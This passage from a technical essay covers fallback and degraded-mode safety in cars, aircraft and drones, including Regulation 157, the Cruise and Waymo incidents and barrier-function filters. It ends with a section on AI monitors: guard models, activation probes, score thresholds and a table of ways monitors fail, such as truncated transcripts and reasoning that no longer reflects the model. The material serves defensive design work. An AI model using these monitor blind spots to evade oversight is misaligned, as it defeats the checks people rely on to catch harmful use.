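The half-second limit depends on the situation as much as on the engine. If the fault adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, a car waiting at a crossing moves ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 0.4 metres in that time, which could be the distance to a pedestrian. On an empty motorway, the same surge might be harmless for several seconds, so engineers have to choose which situation to design for. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that they can record exactly when a fault occurs, but that they commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

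Designers also have to decide whether limp-home is a safe state or only emergency operation. With one pedal sensor left, the car is safe until that sensor fails too. If a second failure within the next hour is very unlikely, an hour of limp-home is acceptable, but a month of it may not be. A driver who gets used to the warning light can end up driving in limp-home indefinitely.

### When losing power is dangerous

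Limp-home mode suits a car with an attentive driver because the driver can still see, steer and brake. The driver can also tell whether the car is on a bridge or next to a lay-by, which the engine computer has no way to detect. The computer therefore only has to prevent unwanted acceleration and leave enough power to reach a sensible place to stop.

The power a car needs depends on the road. With 15 kilowatts at the wheels, a 1,500 kg car with typical air resistance can hold about 108 km/h on the level but only about 55 km/h on a 5% climb. A torque cap that seems adequate on a test track could leave the car climbing a motorway hill slowly among lorries.

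The most dangerous moment is when a car switches to a degraded mode. For example, two cars might be travelling at 110 km/h, 60 metres apart, when the one in front loses power and slows at 1 m/s². Its brake lights stay off because nobody has pressed the brake pedal. If the driver behind does not react, the cars collide after 11 seconds, with a speed difference of about 40 km/h. Most drivers would notice well before that, but they would have less time if the car in front lost power while overtaking or joining a motorway.

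In November 2024, Hyundai and Kia recalled about 208,000 electric vehicles in the United States because the unit that charges the 12-volt battery could fail. That battery powers the car's computers. After the unit failed, the driver saw warnings and the car entered a reduced-power "limp-home" mode, but the 12-volt battery kept draining. Once it was empty, the car lost all drive, however much charge remained in the main battery. Dealers updated the unit's software and replaced damaged units.

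This was an emergency operation in ISO 26262's terms, and the driver could not easily judge its time limit. A battery with 30 amp-hours left lasts an hour if the car draws 30 amps, but only half an hour at 60 amps. Headlights, wipers and a heater fan all shorten that time, so the car would stop sooner on a wet winter night, when stopping is more dangerous. The hazard lights use the same 12-volt supply. Showing the driver the minutes remaining would have been more useful than only warning of reduced power.

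### How an automated car checks its own sight

Unlike Tesla's supervised system, an automated driving system cannot rely on a person who already knows what is around the car, because it does the steering, braking and watching itself.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed international rules in force and covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. A car may use the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can stop watching the road but must remain available to take over.

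The regulation requires the system to continuously check its own parts and its detection range. For example, the system could confirm that, after the car started, its sensors detected at least one object at or beyond their declared range. This is a stronger check than looking for error messages, because a camera with a dirty lens may report no fault but will not detect a car 150 metres away. The driver cannot switch the system on until it passes the self-check.

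The required range depends on the maximum speed.

| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range |
| --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 46 metres |
| 80 km/h | 60 metres |
| 100 km/h | 90 metres |
| 130 km/h | 150 metres |

These distances assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s². The system has to lower its maximum speed when its sensor range or braking gets worse. If spray cuts the range from 150 metres to 90, the table implies a limit of 100 km/h. But if the wet road also reduces braking to 3 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs about 129 metres to stop, so it would have to slow down further. At 80 km/h it would need 82 metres, plus a little for the system's reaction.

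This lets the car tighten its limits in proportion to the loss of sensing, instead of either driving normally or making an emergency stop. It works only if the car accurately estimates its current sensing range, which is the problem NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's detector.

### Ten seconds to take over

When the lane-keeping system can no longer meet its requirements, it makes a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For a failure or an unexpected event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

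The sequence for an unresponsive driver is:

1. The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It keeps driving, and may slow down.
2. Within four seconds it escalates the warning, which must then include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. After at least ten seconds, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The hazard lights come on and the car slows, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
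4. The car stops, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car will not move again without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the next time the engine starts.

Whether ten seconds is enough for someone who has been reading or watching a film is a separate question about how people respond to alerts.

Touching the wheel is not enough to end the takeover request. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road, so that it doesn't hand control to someone who grabbed the wheel while half asleep. After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, although emergency braking must remain available. The driver is then less likely to be unsure what the car is still doing.

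A takeover request places heavy demands on the failing system. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after the request. If it has not slowed down by then, it needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore keep finding its lane and detecting other cars for about 19 seconds and 524 metres after issuing the request, though its required detection range is only 150 metres. This makes takeover requests a form of fail-operational design, which depends on the car having enough sensing left after the first fault.

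For a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. Under the United Nations text, the failure of a single sensor normally counts as severe only in combination with something else that affects safe operation. This assumes the sensors fail independently, but dirt, low sun or a loose connector could make several fail at once.

### Where should the car stop?

The rules describe the manoeuvre's timing more precisely than its end. BSI, Britain's standards body, published two definitions of a "minimal risk condition" within six months. The January version, in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision when the car cannot complete its trip. The June version defined it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The second definition is easier to test, but it assumes that stopping reduces risk.

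SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a "minimal risk condition" for vehicles. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school research centre, summarised it as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A car stopped in a lane of moving traffic and a car stopped in a parking bay can both fit that description.

Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. The options include a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while stopping, so that it can reach the shoulder.

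The safest places usually require the most sensing, as the table shows.

| Where the car stops | What it still has to do | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once, in its lane | Brake and keep roughly straight | A crash from behind |
| In its lane, after slowing gradually | Follow the lane and detect what is ahead | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |
| On the hard shoulder | Also detect vehicles beside and behind it | A crash while changing lanes |
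| In a parking place off the road | Drive almost normally for several minutes | A long journey with poor sensing |

A car that has lost its rear sensors may be unable to use the shoulder, even if it is empty and the best place to stop. The regulation forbids a lane change when a failure limits the system's ability to make it safely, so the car must stop in its lane unless the driver takes over.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degradations. This seems right, because no single response suits every failure. A car that has lost its steering can only brake, but that would be too drastic for a car with one weak camera, which could drive slowly to a car park.

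Stopping in the lane is sometimes the best choice. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) lists conditions in which it is the preferred or only possible action, such as when heavy, slow-moving traffic prevents a faulty car from leaving its lane. A rear-end crash is less likely to be serious at low speed, and forcing a way across the traffic may be riskier than stopping.

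### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. It issued them as a Global Technical Regulation and as UN Regulation No. 185, which have largely the same technical content. The rules cover both cars that need a person to take over and cars that do not. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

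Neither text was binding on carmakers by early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the agreement underlying the Global Technical Regulation is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why.

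Regulation 157 remains in place, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

The new rules contain fewer fixed numbers than Regulation 157. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits sensor failures, which are too varied for any list of tests to cover. But this approach depends heavily on who checks the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a documentation exercise.

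The texts also replace "minimal risk condition" with the more modest "mitigated risk condition". A car with a broken sensor can reduce its risk, but nobody can easily prove that it has reached the minimum. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the end state as fully stopped with the parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, and the rules do not specify how the car should reach that state.

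Manufacturers must report when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails to. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the text does not require a report when the car stops successfully in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make clear that every car leaving the conditions it was built for must aim for a safe and legal stopping place, whether or not it has a person to take over. Without reports of bad stops, regulators will find it hard to tell how often cars achieve that aim.

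Consumer Reports asked for US crash reports to state whether a system failed, whether it requested a takeover or began a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wanted companies to report miles driven, since a count of incidents means little without mileage.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but also hit her, and she ended up partly underneath it. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

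Cruise said the car's collision detection had misclassified a frontal collision with a person as a side collision. The car therefore moved to clear the lane, as its software was designed to do after some kinds of collision. That manoeuvre makes sense if another car has scraped a door and traffic is approaching.

Other evidence could have corrected the mistake. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for the company's lawyers, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. The car ended its pull-over early after detecting that one wheel was turning abnormally, but it had no rule connecting this to the possibility of a person under the car.

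In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, similar crashes with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Years of testing could miss crashes that rare, but a large fleet would drive enough miles to encounter them.

Staying still has its own risks, so whether the car should move depends on the evidence. If there is even a 1% chance that somebody is under the car, moving it could cause a terrible injury in one case out of 100. Waiting a few minutes with the hazard lights on is probably much less dangerous on a city street with slow traffic. On a motorway at night, a person under the car is less likely and a crash from behind is more likely. A car that has just hit something and doesn't know what it was should give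 great weight to the possibility that someone is underneath, at least until a camera, a remote operator or someone at the scene has ruled it out.

A human driver might also have failed to see the woman, but would have known that they had just hit a person. Regulation 157 sets a similar standard, under which the system should respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise and would have to respond to under traffic law.

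California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after its motor vehicle department complained that the company had not initially disclosed the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a fine of 500,000 dollars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The dragging occurred during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and a reporting rule based only on whether the car eventually stopped would have counted that manoeuvre as a success.

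### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the road. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

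The cars' sensors still worked, but the traffic signals they normally use for information had gone dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had planned for this by having its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, though a car may also ask for a confirmation check before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

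Waymo did not publish its figures, but invented ones can show how quickly such a queue grows. If a remote team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally gets 40, no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting and a new request takes nearly seven minutes to answer. The confirmation check was a sensible fallback when one car needed help, but the power cut was a common cause that made hundreds need it at once.

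Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waiting might look cautious for a single car, but several waiting cars could together block a street that a fire engine needed. A safety assessment of a single vehicle would miss this, much as Boeing's assessment of a single MCAS activation missed the effect of repeated ones.

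Waymo eventually paused service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. These stops were better than the ones they were meant to resolve because the cars pulled over and Waymo coordinated them.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it gave the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for police and fire services.

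The first change should shorten the queue, because a car with information about a power cut needs to send fewer requests about dark lights. But it also removes some human checks at junctions that may be unusually confusing. During this outage, police officers were directing traffic at some of them, so following the four-way-stop rule there would have been wrong. Waymo has not published how many requests its staff answered by telling a car to do something different, and without that figure we can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

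## What can be guaranteed when the state is uncertain?

Engineers chose most of the fallbacks described so far by judgement and testing. For some systems, they can also prove that a safety layer will keep the machine within its limits even when its measurements are only roughly right. The proof holds only if they know how wrong the measurements could be, and the machine must act more cautiously as the measurements get worse.

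### A controller, a gate and a fallback

In runtime assurance, an unverified controller proposes each action and a gate checks it. If the action fails the check, a simple, verified fallback takes over. Engineers can then retrain or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument.

The classic version is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Simplex as switching control to the simple backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on this design for machines with learned components, and sets the gate's thresholds using failures found in earlier testing.

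According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), the safety case must cover both the fallback's own software and any sensors, power supplies, processors and timing that the parts share. It must also show that the gate detects a hazard early enough, and that the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

### Barrier functions

A gate that only accepts or refuses can be abrupt. A safety filter is a gentler gate, which changes the requested action by as little as it can. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how much margin the system has in state x. It is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy:

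dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 2 metres per second. h is a control barrier function only if, in every state within the limits, the machine has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

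*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a related filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant, so it is close to zero far from the limits and rises to 100% at the boundary. In 14 scenarios over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of the restricted airspace, but it exceeded its load-factor limit by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

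None of those scenarios involved a faulty sensor. If the state is uncertain, the filter has to consider every state s that is consistent with the measurement, and find one action that satisfies the condition in all of them:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(s), for every possible s

### A car that is unsure of its distance

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and its sensor shows a stationary obstacle d = 50 metres ahead. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so its spare distance is:

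h = d − v²/10

This reaches zero at v = √(10 × 50) ≈ 22.4 m/s, which is the speed limit. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap to the obstacle, so the spare distance stays constant and full braking always satisfies the barrier condition.

If the reading could be wrong by up to 20 metres, the obstacle is somewhere between 30 and 70 metres away. The speed limit must be safe at 30 metres, which gives √(10 × 30) ≈ 17.3 m/s.

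| Largest possible error | Nearest the obstacle could be | Speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 50 m | 22.4 m/s (80 km/h) |
| 10 m | 40 m | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 20 m | 30 m | 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 30 m | 20 m | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 40 m | 10 m | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 |

The filter starts to act before the car reaches the limit. With α at 1 per second, the barrier condition limits acceleration to 5 × (h/v − 1). At 15 m/s with an exact reading, the car has 27.5 metres to spare and may accelerate at up to 4.2 m/s². With an error of up to 20 metres, only 7.5 metres are certain, and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

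The limit falls gradually as the sensing gets worse, as it does under UN Regulation 157. The drawback is that the car is often more cautious than it needs to be. If the obstacle really is 50 metres away, a car doing 17.3 m/s could stop with 20 metres to spare. At this lower limit, a kilometre takes 58 seconds instead of 45. The last 10 metres of error lower the limit by 10 m/s, compared with only 2.4 m/s for the first 10 metres.

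With an error of 50 metres, the obstacle could be touching the bumper. A stationary car can stay where it is, but for a moving car, no action satisfies the condition at every possible distance, not even full braking. The same can happen in more complicated systems. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the region the filter can certify grows as the error bounds shrink, but if that region is empty, the filter's calculation may have no solution.

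### When caution does not point one way

In the braking example, slowing down is the right response whatever the true distance is, but steering is harder. A robot should pass to the right of an obstacle that is slightly to its left, and vice versa. If the position error is large enough that the obstacle could be on either side, no single steering command is safe in every possible state. The filter may then halt the robot even though there is plenty of room on both sides.

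Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, find that filters are overly cautious when they must satisfy the condition in every possible state. Filters that instead use the best estimate and add a safety margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows.

Their compromise uses the worst case for how the margin would change if the robot did nothing, but the best estimate for the effect of steering, so the robot can commit to one side. After choosing an action, the filter can check whether that action is safe in every possible state, but this check does not always succeed. The researchers also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. It is faster and less cautious, but has no formal guarantee. A four-legged robot using the network crossed a field of obstacles despite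 position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested several margins on a tracked robot driving on a raised platform. With no margin for position error, the robot fell off after 24 seconds. One method, whose margin did not respond to changes in the error, had been safe in simulation but broke the limits on the real robot. A large fixed margin kept the robot safe, but the robot deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds when the margin followed the current uncertainty. A filter therefore benefits from an up-to-date estimate of its own error, if the estimate is right.

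### A fallback that can do without the lost sensor

Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 17.3 m/s with a 20-metre error when its distance sensor fails completely. The possible error rises above 50 metres, so the filter can no longer certify any action from the current reading. But just before the failure, the obstacle was at least 30 metres away, and full braking takes 30 metres. The car can stop in time without another reading if it brakes immediately, but if it waits half a second, it travels almost 9 metres first and may hit the obstacle. A real limit would need to allow for that delay.

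This works because full braking does not need the distance sensor, whereas pulling over to the hard shoulder might. The A330's procedure for unreliable airspeed does not need the lost sensor either, because the crew can set a known pitch and thrust without the Pitot tubes.

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, prove a guarantee of this kind for systems with imprecise measurements and limited power to brake or turn. The engineer first defines a backup set, a small region in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. The filter then works as follows:

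1. From the estimated state, it simulates what the fallback would do over the next few seconds.
2. It surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, given the largest possible error.
3. It allows actions that keep the whole tube within the limits and keep its end inside the backup set.
4. If it cannot find such an action, it uses the fallback.

If the tube initially lies inside the limits and ends in the backup set, the true state stays safe. The fallback always gives the machine a safe action within its physical limits. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that must not spin faster than 0.1 radians per second, with an initial error of up to 0.02. The new filter kept the spacecraft within the limit, while a standard filter that treated the estimate as exact let it spin too fast.

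The tube can become very wide. In the general version of the proof, its radius grows as e^(Lτ), where τ is the time ahead and L describes how quickly nearby states can move apart. If L is 1 per second, a one-metre radius grows to about 20 metres after three seconds. Tighter bounds exist for simpler systems.

The fallback in this proof also uses the estimated state, so the error must stay bounded while the system is in the backup set. For a camera-based system, the paper suggests placing the backup set where many features are visible. The guarantee therefore covers an inaccurate sensor but not necessarily one that has failed completely. A parked car with its brake on stays safe without sensors, but an aircraft has no equivalent state because it must keep measuring its attitude in flight.

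### Drones with degraded satellite navigation

A safety layer can also give a worst-case estimate to the primary controller. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared this with filtering the controller's actions. They simulated delivery drones on crossing and merging routes over a city, with about 65 aircraft in each episode. Each drone had a neural network, trained on accurate positions, that kept it away from the others by decreasing, holding or increasing its speed.

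The researchers then degraded the satellite navigation. At the highest level of degradation, each position coordinate could be wrong by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 m/s. They chose the errors to make drones seem further apart than they were. A near collision meant two drones passing within 100 metres of each other.

Both filters began by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data. The action filter checked the network's chosen action against a barrier function in that situation and overrode it if necessary. The observation filter gave the network the worst-case positions and speeds as input and did not override its actions.

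Action filtering made no measurable difference to safety. Observation filtering cut near collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02 across all degradation levels. In these results, the filter assumed errors of up to 70% of the maximum.

| Largest position error | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
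| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With perfect navigation, the filter increased near collisions from about two to about eight over the 100 episodes run for each configuration. The exact ratio is uncertain because these counts are small, but drones may plausibly cause some near collisions by reacting to dangers that don't exist. A layer that could detect when navigation is working well might avoid this by reducing the correction.

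Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the filters to how far ahead each method looks. The network had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, but the barrier function looked one second ahead, and its overrides interrupted those sequences. Another possible reason is that the action filter predicted the effect of one drone's speed change as if the other would hold its speed, when both were adjusting.

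The result may not apply to action filters in general. The filter tested used a hand-designed barrier function, could choose from only three actions, and worked with a network that had never trained alongside it. All the evidence comes from simulation, and the researchers assumed the headings were correct.

Action filtering's condition can support a formal guarantee that does not depend on the network, an advantage that collision counts do not measure. Observation filtering improves the primary controller's information but does not limit its actions, so it relies on the network to respond sensibly to unfavorable observations. I would therefore not treat observation filtering as a replacement for an independent safety layer, though a designer could use both.

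### Two states that look the same

Some uncertainty defeats every possible gate. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies whenever two states produce similar data but require different actions. Suppose a car is driving through fog, and the road ahead is either clear or blocked by a stopped vehicle. Driving on is safe only if the road is clear. Three quantities matter:

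- The risk is the chance that the gate allows an unsafe action when the road is blocked.
- The lost usefulness is the chance that the gate refuses to let the car drive on when the road is clear.
- The distinguishability is how well the data separate the two states, from 0 (identical data) to 1 (data that never overlap).

The theorem states that these must add up to at least 1:

risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

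Suppose the distinguishability is 0.3 and the gate lets the car drive on 90% of the time when the road is clear. Because the gate decides from the data alone, that rate can be at most 30 percentage points lower when the road is blocked, so the gate lets the car drive into danger at least 60% of the time. To cut that risk to 1%, it would have to refuse at least 69% of the time on a clear road. A gate with 1% risk and 1% lost usefulness needs a distinguishability of at least 0.98.

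These percentages apply to each state separately. If blocked roads are rare, crashes will be rare too, but little of that will be due to the gate.

The lorry's speed limiter is an extreme case because a parked lorry and a moving one with a broken wire have a distinguishability of zero when the pulse counter is the only sensor. With only that sensor, a limiter that always lets a parked lorry pull away must also allow full throttle whenever the wire is broken. Remembering the previous speed or measuring the engine's speed helps because these data differ between the two states.

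Taking more readings from the same sensor helps only if the readings differ at least slightly between the states. If fog completely hides a stopped vehicle in every picture, a hundred pictures are no better than one. A learned model can also make states indistinguishable by discarding information. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world models that two histories can look equivalent for predicting a reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

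Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without telling the states apart:

- Rule out the dangerous state in advance. UN Regulation 157 does something like this by allowing automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians, though a ban does not make a pedestrian impossible.
- Choose an action that is safe in both states, such as slowing down enough to stop within the visible distance.
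- Hand over to the fallback if no ordinary action is safe in both.

### Ten attempts at the same gate

A gate can also fail because the controller keeps trying. Many learned controllers generate several proposals, or propose something else after a refusal. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

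1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 50 attempts it is 92%. The controller does not have to be malicious for this to happen, since ordinary retrying is enough.

The figure depends on how the errors are related. If the gate makes the same mistake about every proposal, ten attempts are no worse than one, and the chance stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, it rises to 50%. A designer who doesn't know which case applies could limit the controller to ten attempts and tighten the test to a 0.5% chance of error on each.

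The better solution is to decide which actions are safe before considering any proposal. In the braking example, the gate calculates a limit of 17.3 m/s from the distance and its possible error. It then rejects every speed above that limit, however many the controller proposes. The gate can still be wrong if the true distance is less than 30 metres, but retrying does not make that more likely.

Wan and colleagues prove that the right quantity to control is the chance that the approved set contains an unsafe action. Even a controller with access to the true state and the gate's mistakes can do no worse than propose an unsafe action whenever the approved set contains one. The chance of executing an unsafe proposal therefore stays below a given level for every controller if and only if the chance of an unsafe action in the approved set does. If the fallback is also sound, engineers can replace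 the controller without weakening the guarantee.

That result holds only if the controller cannot bypass the gate. A gate that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence fails this condition, because an unreliable controller can report high confidence every time.

### Where the error bound comes from

Several assumptions behind these proofs often fail in practice. The model of the machine may be wrong. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², stopping from 17.3 m/s takes 50 metres instead of 30, so the limit is unsafe even with an accurate distance. Van Wijk and colleagues do not account for model errors in their proof. The gate and the fallback may also share a power supply or a sensor with the component that has failed.

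The most important assumption is that the designer knows the largest possible measurement error. Rober et al. and van Wijk et al. both start from a known bound. On a real robot, Daş et al. used a 95% confidence interval from the robot's navigation software. Even if that software is perfectly calibrated, the true position will sometimes lie outside the interval.

Small chances of error also add up over many decisions. A controller that acts 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If the true state has a one-in-a-million chance of lying outside the bound at each decision, adding those chances guarantees only that the chance of it happening within an hour is at most 18%. The real figure may be much lower, because errors at neighbouring moments tend to occur together. Wan and colleagues recommend bounds that hold for the whole run at once. They also warn against combining separate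 intervals. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% interval, the chance that all of them lie inside their intervals is only 51%.

A sensor fault can make the bound useless, because navigation software usually calculates its uncertainty from a model of ordinary errors, which doesn't cover a blocked probe or a spoofed signal. In the BEA's example of a blocked probe, the airspeed reading was 175 knots too low. A filter that allowed for an error of 10 knots would have calculated its limits from the wrong speed. The proofs therefore still depend on health checks to detect the fault and widen the bound before the filter allows something dangerous.

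Choosing a very large bound from the start is also only a partial solution. When the drones' observation filter was set for the maximum error, it caused more near collisions under perfect navigation than having no filter. When it was set for only 10% of the maximum, it gave little protection once the real error reached 25%. Zongo and Wei suggest setting the bound by location, at about 70% to 100% of their maximum among tall buildings and 40% to 50% in suburbs. Even the highest setting covers errors of only 60 metres in each coordinate, but a spoofer can shift the reported position by miles.

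## What are the sensors of an AI monitor, and how do they fail?

The safety filters for cars and drones use measurements of distance and speed, and engineers can often estimate how wrong those measurements might be. A monitor of a language model has to determine something less definite, such as whether a request is for help with a cyberattack. No instrument measures that, so the nearest thing the monitor has to a sensor is a stream of text or numbers from the model, plus a classifier trained to interpret it.

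### What a monitor can read

A monitor can use four kinds of input:

- Prompts and outputs, meaning what the user wrote and what the model answered. A guard model, which is a second language model such as Meta's Llama Guard, reads this text and labels it safe or unsafe.
- Tool calls and logs, which record the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the results it got back.
- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, which many models produce before they answer or act.
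- Activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads them.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents uses the first three. According to IT Brief UK, it receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and sends people only the interactions that look problematic.

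Probes need access to the model's internals, but they take little compute to run because they reuse activations the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes performed about as well as a full language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### From input to score to decision

A guard model's verdict comes with a probability score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, with the rest going to irrelevant words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

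A simple linear probe multiplies each token's activations x_j by a list of learned weights w, then averages the results over all n tokens:

s = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. Designers set the threshold using examples, for instance so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless.

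Some systems combine both kinds of classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

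If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

### How physical sensor failures carry over

Most of the ways a physical sensor fails have a counterpart here.

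| Physical sensor | AI monitor | Can the monitor's software detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reading arrives | A log is missing, or the classifier times out | Yes, if it expects an entry for every action |
| The reading is old | The monitor works from an outdated record of the system | Yes, if the record carries a time |
| The sensor covers only part of the scene | The transcript is too long, and the software cuts some of it | Yes, if it records the cut |
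| Every reading is off by the same amount | A new model version shifts all of a probe's scores | Not from the scores alone |
| Conditions differ from those it was built for | The language, format or length is unfamiliar | Sometimes |
| The sensor has come loose from what it measures | The written reasoning no longer reflects what drives the model | Rarely |

A cut transcript can resemble the lorry's broken wire, because the guard may return an ordinary "safe" for text that it never received.

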